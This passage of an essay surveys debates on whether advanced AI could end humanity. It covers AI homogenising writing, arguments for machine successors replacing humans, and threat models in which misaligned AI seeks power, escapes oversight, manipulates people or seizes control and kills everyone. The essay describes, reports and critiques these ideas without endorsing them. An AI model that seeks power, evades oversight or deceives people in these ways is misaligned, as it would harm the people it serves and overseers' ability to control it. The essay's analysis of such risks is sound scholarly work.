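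The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds "partial support" in controlled studies. In one, access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% rise in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so people with no strong opinion may have been the ones who let it write for them. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave three AI models 86 student essays from 2021, along with the expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small, varied changes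 when revising, while the models changed all the essays in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

Convergence across whole populations is harder to show. Researchers often look for it by converting texts into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are on average. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives on one Reddit forum had begun to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals on another had changed far less. When they swapped every comment for a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained, so the method had mostly measured comment length. With a corrected measure, the two camps did grow more alike between 2019 and 2022, but they stopped before ChatGPT's release. This doesn't undermine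 the controlled experiments, but claims that AI has already made online culture more uniform need better evidence.

### Eisikovits on human capacities

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits expects AI to diminish people rather than kill them. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), he calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because AI can wear away abilities and experiences that people think essential to being human. He argues that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who gets a loan will gradually lose the ability to make those judgments themselves. Recommendation systems make chance discoveries rarer, and chatbots threaten the writing assignments that teach students to think critically. "The human species will survive such losses," he writes, but in an impoverished form.

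Researchers can test his prediction about judgement, and the Polish doctors are the sort of case he had in mind. The Norwegian trial suggests that such a loss might not last if people go back to working unaided. His examples also bear on permanent disempowerment, because a society whose officials and doctors had forgotten how to make decisions would find it harder to take them back from AI, even if no AI system tried to prevent it.

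Eisikovits's confidence about survival rests on a different claim, that AI is "simply nowhere near" being able to do the kind of damage that pandemics and nuclear weapons do. He wrote that existing systems only carried out specific tasks, could not plan the steps towards a goal, and lacked independent access to infrastructure. The break-outs of summer 2026 showed that this description is out of date. They don't show that AI could kill everyone, but his argument that it couldn't needs new support. The erosion of human abilities isn't evidence against extinction either, since both could happen.

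### How far the objection reaches

The first two premises are sound. The third is also true, but anyone able to check it would find it true, because only survivors can check. If a thousand planets with people like us each went through ten upheavals, and each upheaval had a one-in-two chance of killing everyone on the planet, then on average about one planet would still have people at the end. Its historians could truthfully write that their kind had survived every upheaval, but they would be badly mistaken to conclude that upheavals are safe.

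The example doesn't show that our own past was nearly as dangerous. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years, which is fair evidence that hazards present throughout that time, such as volcanoes and asteroids, seldom wipe out a species like ours, but AI was not one of those hazards. Every case of continuity above also depended on living members of a population who had children, taught them a language or wrote things down. The record is therefore good evidence of how people cope with change when some of them survive it, but it offers little evidence about an event that leaves no survivors.

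Survivors can still learn from disasters that came close to extinction. The epidemics in the Americas, together with war and slavery, killed about nine people in ten and still left millions alive. It is therefore fair to object that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the last few per cent would die, including those on remote islands and in the far north. The comparison with disease is limited, however, because a virus does not search for the people it has missed, as Soares fears an AI system could.

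The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI can affect people in different ways. Yakura and colleagues describe chatbots as a new medium of communication, after writing, the printing press, broadcasting and the internet. To the extent that AI is a medium, the premise holds and history is a reasonable guide, since people absorb what a medium offers, resist some of it and carry on. But people who warn of extinction have in mind an AI that, unlike a book or a radio, acts on its own goals. Anyone who assumes that such a system would only change culture is already assuming the disputed point, that people would survive it.

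Even if the objection's conclusion is true, it offers less comfort than it seems to. Many indigenous peoples survived the conquest of the Americas but lost control of their land and laws for centuries, and they have never regained much of that control. The conclusion would still hold if humanity survived but was permanently disempowered.

The objection is most useful against the habit of calling every loss an end. If borrowing vocabulary or getting worse at spotting polyps counted as the end of humanity, humanity would have ended many times already, and the phrase would no longer distinguish these losses from the death of everyone. The habit can also harm survivors. Colonial governments often spoke of indigenous peoples as vanished or about to vanish, which made it easier to ignore their claims to land. It also hides the difference between losses that people can reverse and losses that they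 cannot. Doctors can go back to practising without AI, and people did learn Cornish again from old texts, but both kinds of recovery require people who are still alive to learn.

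## Whether machine successors would count as humanity's survival

Some writers on AI think that human culture could continue without living people to learn it. They argue that an AI that adopted our science, art and language and developed them further would be humanity's heir, and that a world without human beings would not necessarily mean humanity had failed.

### Who holds the successor view

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its best-known image in a 1989 article, where he described the machines that would replace us as "the children of our minds". He also called himself "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Torres quotes both phrases in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024). Moravec expected that these machines would soon design and build themselves, and so would no longer need anything from the society that built them.

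Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

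Even if every step is true, the argument shows only that unaided humans would lose power. It doesn't require anyone to die, and if augmented humans ended up in charge, the result might be what we have called transformation. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sutton has gone further elsewhere. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

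When Patel asked how people should feel about succession, Sutton said it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as part of humanity, and that we could celebrate them as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel replied that the label would not settle much, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present is "pretty bad". He also wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But he has suggested more than once, including in his talk *The future of AI* (2026), that AI can be seen as an inevitable step in the development of the universe. These positions are hard to reconcile, since people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they do.

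In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson writes, "Today, future AIs are our descendants, not co-existing rivals." Evolved creatures, he argues, are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, as he explains it, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing caused and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause more of the same. Features can be passed on through culture as well as DNA. A novel therefore counts as its author's descendant, and so, in a feeble way, does a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles.

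Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well because they absorb nearly everything in our culture that they can. But an AI that killed everyone's children would do about as much harm to our other descendants as possible. It would also be a rival living alongside us by then, so Hanson's own distinction gives people a reason to be wary of it. A reader objected in a comment on the post that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such.

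The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks developers of advanced AI should aim for a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the quotation from WIRED's report on a symposium called "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed at a symposium on the same idea, saying that AI could be "just a tool for us".

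Faggella would presumably reject a successor that turned out to be stupid or cruel. According to Truthdig, Google co-founder Larry Page is more trusting and thinks the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Moravec and Sutton mainly predict what will happen, whereas Faggella says what developers should aim for, so someone could accept the prediction and still oppose the aim.

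Others want people to become the machines. In 2017 Sam Altman wrote that humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that he later signed up with a start-up to have his brain digitised when he dies. Elon Musk used the same metaphor on X in October 2026, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species, though the post doesn't say what would happen to humans afterwards.

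In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the usual label for the successor view hides a second group, who reject replacement by a separate AI but want transformed versions of themselves to take over from the biological species. According to Torres, both groups favour extinction. That is correct about *Homo sapiens*, but people in the second group hope to survive in another form, for example as uploads, while those in the first are content to be replaced.

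### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful case for giving way to machines comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
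3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive could support artificial beings with much better lives.
5. People could make the change in relative comfort.

He concludes that, once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

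Shiller assumes the first two premises and mostly argues for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts with a country that burns fuel for a small gain now and leaves a ruined climate. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from it would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think it is wrong. The duty not to harm the future must therefore concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, rather than being owed to particular individuals. Shiller argues that if this makes it wrong to choose a worse future over an ordinary one, it is hard to see why it would be fine to choose an ordinary future over a much better one.

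He adds that almost every large policy has good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the harms counted, nearly all such policies would be forbidden, so the benefits must have some weight too.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and limitation make life worthwhile. He replies that designers could give artificial beings the right amount of both, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. The second is that medicine could improve humans instead. He answers that our bodies are hard to repair and expensive to feed. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that designed beings could vary far more than we do, and that if the species does have value of its own, keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would be in the spirit of his proposal. If those communities survived, humans would not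 be extinct, though they would probably have lost any real influence over the future.

The proposal excludes force and suicide. Shiller imagines each generation having fewer children, or none, and leaves open whether people have a duty to do this or whether it would merely be good and decent. Truthdig lists him among advocates of human extinction without mentioning these limits. The limits follow from his argument, because a massacre would seriously harm the people alive at the time, and the third premise would no longer apply.

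The fifth premise is more doubtful than Shiller allows. He says the last humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. But people who had wanted grandchildren, or who had worked for causes they expected other humans to take up, might still feel they had lost a great deal. Shiller says the argument can be read as a reductio, which means that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which assumption is false.

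### Kinship and humanity's own value

Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He observed that racists usually feel they have to add some claim about the other group's intelligence or character, because others would not accept skin colour alone as a reason, whereas "that is a human being" is already a reason to help someone. Williams did not think that humans matter more from the universe's point of view, since he thought the universe has no point of view. He imagined wise and benevolent visitors from space who conclude that the world would go better without us. He thought it would be absurd for people to feel bound to help the visitors get rid of humanity, and fair to ask anyone who did which side they were on.

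The essay *Why I am not a successionist* uses ancestry to distinguish survival from replacement. It contrasts our own ancestors, who gradually turned into us, with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The author would rather our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total happiness, but would accept a worthy AI successor if extinction were almost unavoidable.

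These replies justify preferring humans, but they don't establish where kinship has to stop. A person who spent thirty years raising an artificial child might feel kinship with the child. Loyalty to one's own kind also doesn't permit cruelty to other kinds.

Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, a claim that doesn't rest on loyalty to humanity. He compares humanity to great works of art and wonders of nature, and argues that we should preserve it, provided that it flourishes and doesn't merely survive. If Frick is right, Shiller's exchange involves a loss that Shiller leaves out, just as a museum that burned a Rembrandt to make room for a better painting would still have lost the Rembrandt.

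But this kind of value doesn't always count against successors. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They propose creating silicon-based successors to pass on that value if the Earth becomes uninhabitable for creatures like us. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, describes two ways to value human culture that would also lead to different views of machine successors. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler stresses that people want the things they value to last. Knutzen thinks extinction would also be bad because it would leave long projects such as science incomplete. A machine that finished our physics might satisfy much of Knutzen's concern, but not Scheffler's if friendships and family celebrations had disappeared.

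### Fanciullo's argument against additional values

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that humanity has no such value beyond the welfare of the individuals in it. His argument proceeds in small steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there will be a million more human lives, each either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). If all of them are bad, total welfare is −1,000,000, and Fanciullo expects nearly everyone to agree that extinction would be better. If all are good, the total is +1,000,000, and humanity should continue. As the bad lives are changed into good ones, one at a time, continuing at some point becomes better than extinction.

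If only welfare matters, this happens as soon as the total rises above zero. Someone who believes that humanity has value of its own has to choose where it happens, and Fanciullo thinks every choice is bad. They might say that humanity has this value only when total welfare isn't negative, as some of them seem to. Then the value makes a difference only in an exact tie, with 500,000 lives of each kind, which is a very small role for a "final value". Or they might say that it can outweigh some misery, perhaps down to a total of −10,000, but Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose that number over −9,000 or −200,000.

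They could also say that the two kinds of value can't be compared precisely. It seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater one. Similarly, for a range of totals below zero, continuing might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo replies that this range must end somewhere, because a million bad lives are clearly worse than none, and that the end point would be just as arbitrary.

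The objection would also count against values that people clearly hold. A couple might accept lower pay to live near their parents without being able to name the salary at which they would move away, and nobody would infer that they don't value living nearby. Most trade-offs between different values are imprecise in this way. Still, Fanciullo shows that people who believe humanity has value of its own have said very little about how much, which matters when the alternative is a large gain in welfare.

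His cases also compare poor lives with no lives, whereas Shiller compares decent human lives with better artificial ones. If Fanciullo is right, Shiller's conclusion faces one fewer obstacle, because a happy machine would seem to contribute as much as an equally happy person. Williams's reply would remain, since it doesn't depend on human survival making the world better.

### Would anyone be there?

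If machine successors had no experiences, they would have no well-being, and most of the case for replacing humanity with them would fail. Shiller defends machine consciousness in a footnote. He argues that neurons seem to control what we do, so if engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they should be able to build creatures that act as we do. We attribute experiences to other animals because similar processes make them behave like us, and he thinks we should treat machines the same way.

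Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a dog. A chatbot has learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so it could describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any. Dogs do not learn to whimper from human accounts of pain. Shiller's comparison also depends on similar processes, and a future AI may work very differently from a brain. He grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious, but adds that this does not affect the moral question.

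He is right about the moral question in principle, but in practice the doubt should affect what people do, because replacement is permanent. If there were a one-in-five chance that the successors felt nothing, letting humanity die out in their favour would mean a one-in-five risk of having nobody left to enjoy the utopia.

### One ending told in four ways

Suppose in 2200 no biological human is alive, and machines run the Earth. They keep our libraries, extend our science and send probes to other stars. Here are four ways the world might have reached that point.

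| Version | Who dies? | Who consented? | What is passed on? | Is it survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a century, people upload their minds by choice | Nobody, if an upload is the same person; every uploader, if it is a copy | Everyone, in the belief that they would live on | Memories, character, friendships and culture | Yes, if the uploads are conscious and are the same people |
| People stop having children and raise conscious AIs instead | Everyone, in old age | Everyone who chose to be childless | Culture, and perhaps values | Of the culture, but not of the people or the species |
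| An AI kills everyone in a day, and conscious machines then flourish | More than eight billion people | Nobody | Whatever knowledge and art the machines keep | No, though the machines are successors |
| An AI kills everyone in a day, and the machines have no experiences | More than eight billion people | Nobody | Records that nobody will ever enjoy | No |

The first version depends on an unsolved problem about personal identity. Suppose the scan leaves the original brain intact, and a woman wakes up in the clinic to find her upload talking to her from a screen. She would probably not let the staff kill her on the grounds that she would survive as the upload. If the ordinary procedure destroys the brain during the scan, it may kill her too, without giving her a chance to object. Her consent would then rest on a mistake, because she agreed to the procedure expecting to survive it. Some philosophers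 answer that continuity of memory and character is all that matters in survival, even if the upload isn't strictly the same person. On that view, being copied would be nearly as good as living on.

Shiller has something like the second version in mind. Its weak point is also consent. A population dies out if births stay low enough for long enough, so not everyone has to agree, and the few who wanted their children to live in a large human society would not get one. The choice might not be free either. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades the whole world to stop having children, so that the species dies out over 120 years. People arguably consented if it used good arguments, but if it used flattery and lies, it eliminated them without violence.

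The second and third versions could end with exactly the same machines reading the same books, and differ only in what happened to the people. Anyone who judges a history only by its outcome must therefore rate them equally from 2200 onwards. But nobody would say that parents had survived in an heir who murdered them, however well he looked after the family house.

The third and fourth versions might look identical from outside, since the machines in both could compose symphonies and talk about how much they enjoyed them. A person who wanted to bring about the third could not be sure of avoiding the fourth. The usual stories about misaligned AI also give little reason to expect the third, because they concern a system that people built as a tool and that pursues a badly chosen goal, with nothing in its design to make it conscious or kind. The doubt about consciousness also applies to the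 first version. If uploads feel nothing, a century of voluntary uploading would kill everyone who took part, even though the uploads would report that the procedure had gone well.

### How the ethics of extinction judges each version

Torres's three positions on extinction lead to different verdicts on these four versions.

Equivalence theorists, who count only the suffering and early deaths, would find nothing bad in the childless version if people chose it freely and weren't miserable. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar result from contractualism, which bases right and wrong on principles nobody could reasonably reject. She counts physical and psychological harm to existing people against extinction, but not the loss of future people or civilisation.

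An equivalence theorist would also think the extinction equally bad in the third and fourth versions, since the same people die in the same way. On this view, the machines' happiness might be good in itself, but it would not make the extinction less bad. Equivalence theorists could disagree about an instant, painless killing. Those who accept the ancient philosopher Epicurus's argument that death can't harm us, because we are no longer there to be harmed, may find little to object to. Others would say that eight billion people had lost decades of life. Torres suggests that a slower killing would add a special misery, because people who knew that everyone was dying could not console themselves that the world would go on.

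On further-loss views, the state of the world afterwards also matters, and that depends on what the machines are like. Someone who values total happiness would regard the fourth version as far worse than the third. Torres cites an estimate that the reachable universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, and eight billion deaths are almost negligible compared with that number. If digital lives count like human ones, even one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of creating such a civilisation would be worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. A person who simply multiplied would therefore have to prefer a small chance of the third version to the peaceful survival of humanity on Earth. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the multiplication, or to hold that some acts are wrong however much value they produce.

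Other further-loss theorists would still see a loss in the third version. Those who value human friendship or art would not find them replaced by happy machines, though the machines might be enough for someone who cares that the universe contains beings who can act for moral reasons.

Most pro-extinctionists reject violence as a means to extinction, though a fringe group, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for engineered plagues. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts letting the species die out through childlessness but not killing everyone. On his view, extinction by violent AI would be terrible while it happened, but the world afterward would be better than before.

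The successor changes this verdict. If it is bad to bring any being who can suffer into existence, creating billions of conscious machines would repeat the harm, so Benatar's reasoning seems to favour the unfeeling machines of the fourth version over the flourishing ones of the third. Moravec and Faggella want the reverse. Torres calls both camps pro-extinctionist, which is fair if the word refers only to the fate of *Homo sapiens*, but Benatar's camp wants an end to beings who can suffer, while Moravec and Faggella want a great many more minds.

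### What the name "humanity" can change

Bostrom's and Ord's wider definitions would let us call the machines of the third version "humanity". For someone who fears the loss of a long future, much of that future would remain if those machines had minds that could know things, love one another and act well. The machines of the fourth version have no experiences, so calling them "humanity" would not mean that such a future had survived.

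Counting the machines as human would make no difference to the people killed in the attack. Torres remarks that it would make the event more like genocide than the murder of all humanity, but genocide is still mass murder, and the number of dead would be the same.

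## Theoretical arguments that advanced AI would kill everyone

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how one behaves. People who expect one to kill everyone argue that it would have a reason to, based on more general claims about goals, power and how developers train AI.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Soares now heads. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it an easy call that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

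1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its makers do not choose its goals, because nobody knows how to give an AI particular goals.
3. Whatever the goals are, the AI can pursue them better with more resources, and can hardly pursue them at all if people switch it off.
4. This brings it into conflict with people, and it wins.
5. It has no reason to keep people alive.
6. It uses the Earth for its own purposes until nobody can live here.

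The argument applies only if someone builds such a system, a condition stated in the title. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or centuries away, can accept the rest of the argument without being worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's makers would not choose its goals. Scott Alexander, who reviewed their book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises their reasoning in a passage quoted by I'd Rather Be Writing. He says developers have been adding "superficial tendencies towards compliance" and trusting that AI is too dumb for its mistakes to matter. This is a good reason to think that a system's goals may differ from the intended ones. For the argument to work, though, the goals must differ so much that a system clever enough to understand exactly what its makers wanted would still act against them.

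Even if a truly intelligent machine would see that killing is wrong, as people often argue, this might not change what it does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". Bostrom makes the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith notes, however, that the systems people actually build might still tend strongly towards some goals and away from others.

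The claim about resources, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is also supported by an argument. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems, cure a disease or sell shoes will get further with more computers, money and time. The reasoning is sound for goals with no natural end, but much weaker for a system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday, which would gain nothing from vast extra resources. Soares includes this restriction in the Scripps News report, where he refers to a goal "that can be better achieved by running more computers". Reasoning alone doesn't settle whether training would produce open-ended goals.

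Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose to advanced AI, just as the best human players lose badly to modern chess programs. A beginner playing one of these programs can't predict which move will beat him, but he can predict that he will lose. Soares thinks he can predict the end of humanity in the same way, without knowing how it would happen.

A beginner who expects to lose to a strong chess program can rely on many past games, but nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI running on computers that people own and power would start with very little. A chess program with only its king would lose to almost anyone who knew how to give checkmate. Soares answers that he means an AI "that can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes". His reply describes the disputed ability but gives no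 evidence that a machine could have it.

A second comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a cleverer species. Carlsmith calls this kind of argument suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much cleverer. Chimpanzees also played no part in designing humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

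A review in Lawfare concludes that the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Before then, weaker systems might cause accidents that frighten governments into acting, or might help researchers align stronger ones. Soares answers that there may be no clear signal of danger. In his example, people build robots that can make power plants, factories and more robots, and at some moment they "silently cross the point of no return". People would have to stop before that moment, which is a reason for caution even if weaker systems give some warnings.

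Soares expects the deaths to result from indifference rather than malice. If escaped AIs have such a goal, don't care about us and have no reason to build us a safe habitat, he says, then by default "they just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". The conclusion follows fairly directly if the AIs also have the power to do it, but the assumption that they won't care about us is one of the most contested parts of the argument.

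### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's own argument reaches a more cautious conclusion. He published it in April 2021, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

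| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
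| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His low and high guesses for each premise had originally given results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The figures also reflect his 2021 expectations about AI. Someone who now thinks the first premise is certain, but keeps his other numbers, gets 7.9%.

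Carlsmith's argument concludes that humanity will be permanently disempowered, and none of its six premises requires anyone to die. Deriving a probability of extinction from it requires another premise about what the AI systems do with people after taking power.

Carlsmith lists ways in which multiplying the premises' probabilities can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. For example, a world in which AI systems had just caused a trillion dollars of damage would be in serious trouble, so someone who pictures today's world instead will underestimate the probability of the next premise. People also dislike giving probabilities of 95% or more, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound. He rewrote the argument with three premises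 as a check and again got about 5%, though he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They take a short argument for doom, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and ask how it could fail. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories:

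- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody can build AI that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and disable them.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) presents its argument as a reversal of the usual debate, which takes humanity's survival for granted and asks how likely a catastrophe is. Optimists must instead explain how humanity would survive, and each explanation has its own difficulty. A ban on advanced AI would have to hold even though every laboratory and government would gain by breaking it. Accidents have, however, held back other technologies, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. Alignment might require only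 that AI systems be indifferent to us. But if the first superintelligence left for space without harming anyone, the laboratories would try again to build one they could use.

Oversight of AI is imperfect because switches fail and inspectors miss things, and even a small yearly risk adds up over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to last. If the safeguards left a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting two thousand years.

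Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Someone who gives a technical plateau 10%, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40% gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Because the probabilities multiply, moderate disagreements about each story can lead to very different estimates of doom, as they do here, where the pessimist's is 6,561 times the optimist's.

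The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who has no idea and answers "fifty-fifty" every time gets 25% from the argument with two premises, 6.25% from the four survival stories and 1.6% from an argument with six premises like Carlsmith's, without learning anything new about AI. The method is good at showing people where they disagree, but the final percentage is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

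In this calculation, Cappelen and colleagues define "doom" to include extinction, near-extinction, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives. They acknowledge that a stricter definition would give a lower probability.

One critic, Rory Svarc, objects that an AI's reasons for seeking power may not be enough to make it destroy people. On deterrence, Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may have no plausible way to deter something vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that over thousands of years even nation states run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. That reply may be right, but it gives little support to a warning about the next ten years.

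### From takeover to extinction

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but they break the problem into parts, which few other discussions do.

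Greenblatt sees three reasons why AIs in control might kill people. He thinks rapid industrial expansion contributes most to the risk of extinction. AIs that expanded industry as fast as they could might boil the oceans or consume the living world for energy and materials, and people would die as a side effect. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at 15%.

Killing people could also help the AIs win, or stay in power afterwards by removing their only rivals. He gives this a 5% chance of causing extinction if industry hasn't already done so, though he expects it to kill about a quarter of people on average. A weaker AI may be worse in this respect, because it would have more need to kill to be sure of winning. Finally, AIs might actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounted to killing them, perhaps because training had given the AIs odd preferences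 about humans. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of extinction from it at 4%.

One counterargument is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might therefore spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, and it might have picked up some concern for them in training. It might also spare them because someone else would reward it for doing so, such as an alien civilisation that it later met and that preferred humans alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

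He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive of this kind, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, too busy competing with one another, or never get round to it, as large organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep industry from killing everyone. Such a motive would do much less to prevent killings during the takeover, when sparing people could make the takeover fail.

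Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if AIs held all power and had no motive to keep people alive, and Soares says nearly the same. They disagree about how likely that condition is. Soares thinks that goals nobody chose would naturally leave AIs indifferent to people, and that everyone's death is the most likely outcome of the present course. Greenblatt finds it implausible that extinction would be overwhelmingly likely even after a takeover, because an AI can be misaligned enough to seize power and still care a little about people.

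The best reason for siding with Soares is in a reader's comment beneath the notes. The reader argues that an AI would care about actual human beings only if much of alignment had gone right, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. An AI with a distorted form of that concern might be satisfied with crude simulations of people who constantly praised it. The reader puts the chance of any motive to spare us at no more than 10% to 15%, most of it from trade with aliens. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12% raises the chance that the motive is missing or too weak from about 30% to about 90%, so the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

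Greenblatt's figure also depends on his definitions. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them against their will into very different people, but not if they agree to become uploads. If only willing uploads were left, humanity would therefore not be extinct in his sense, although no living *Homo sapiens* would remain. Survival might also be unpleasant. An AI that cared only slightly about people could destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, and they would still have lost all power for good.

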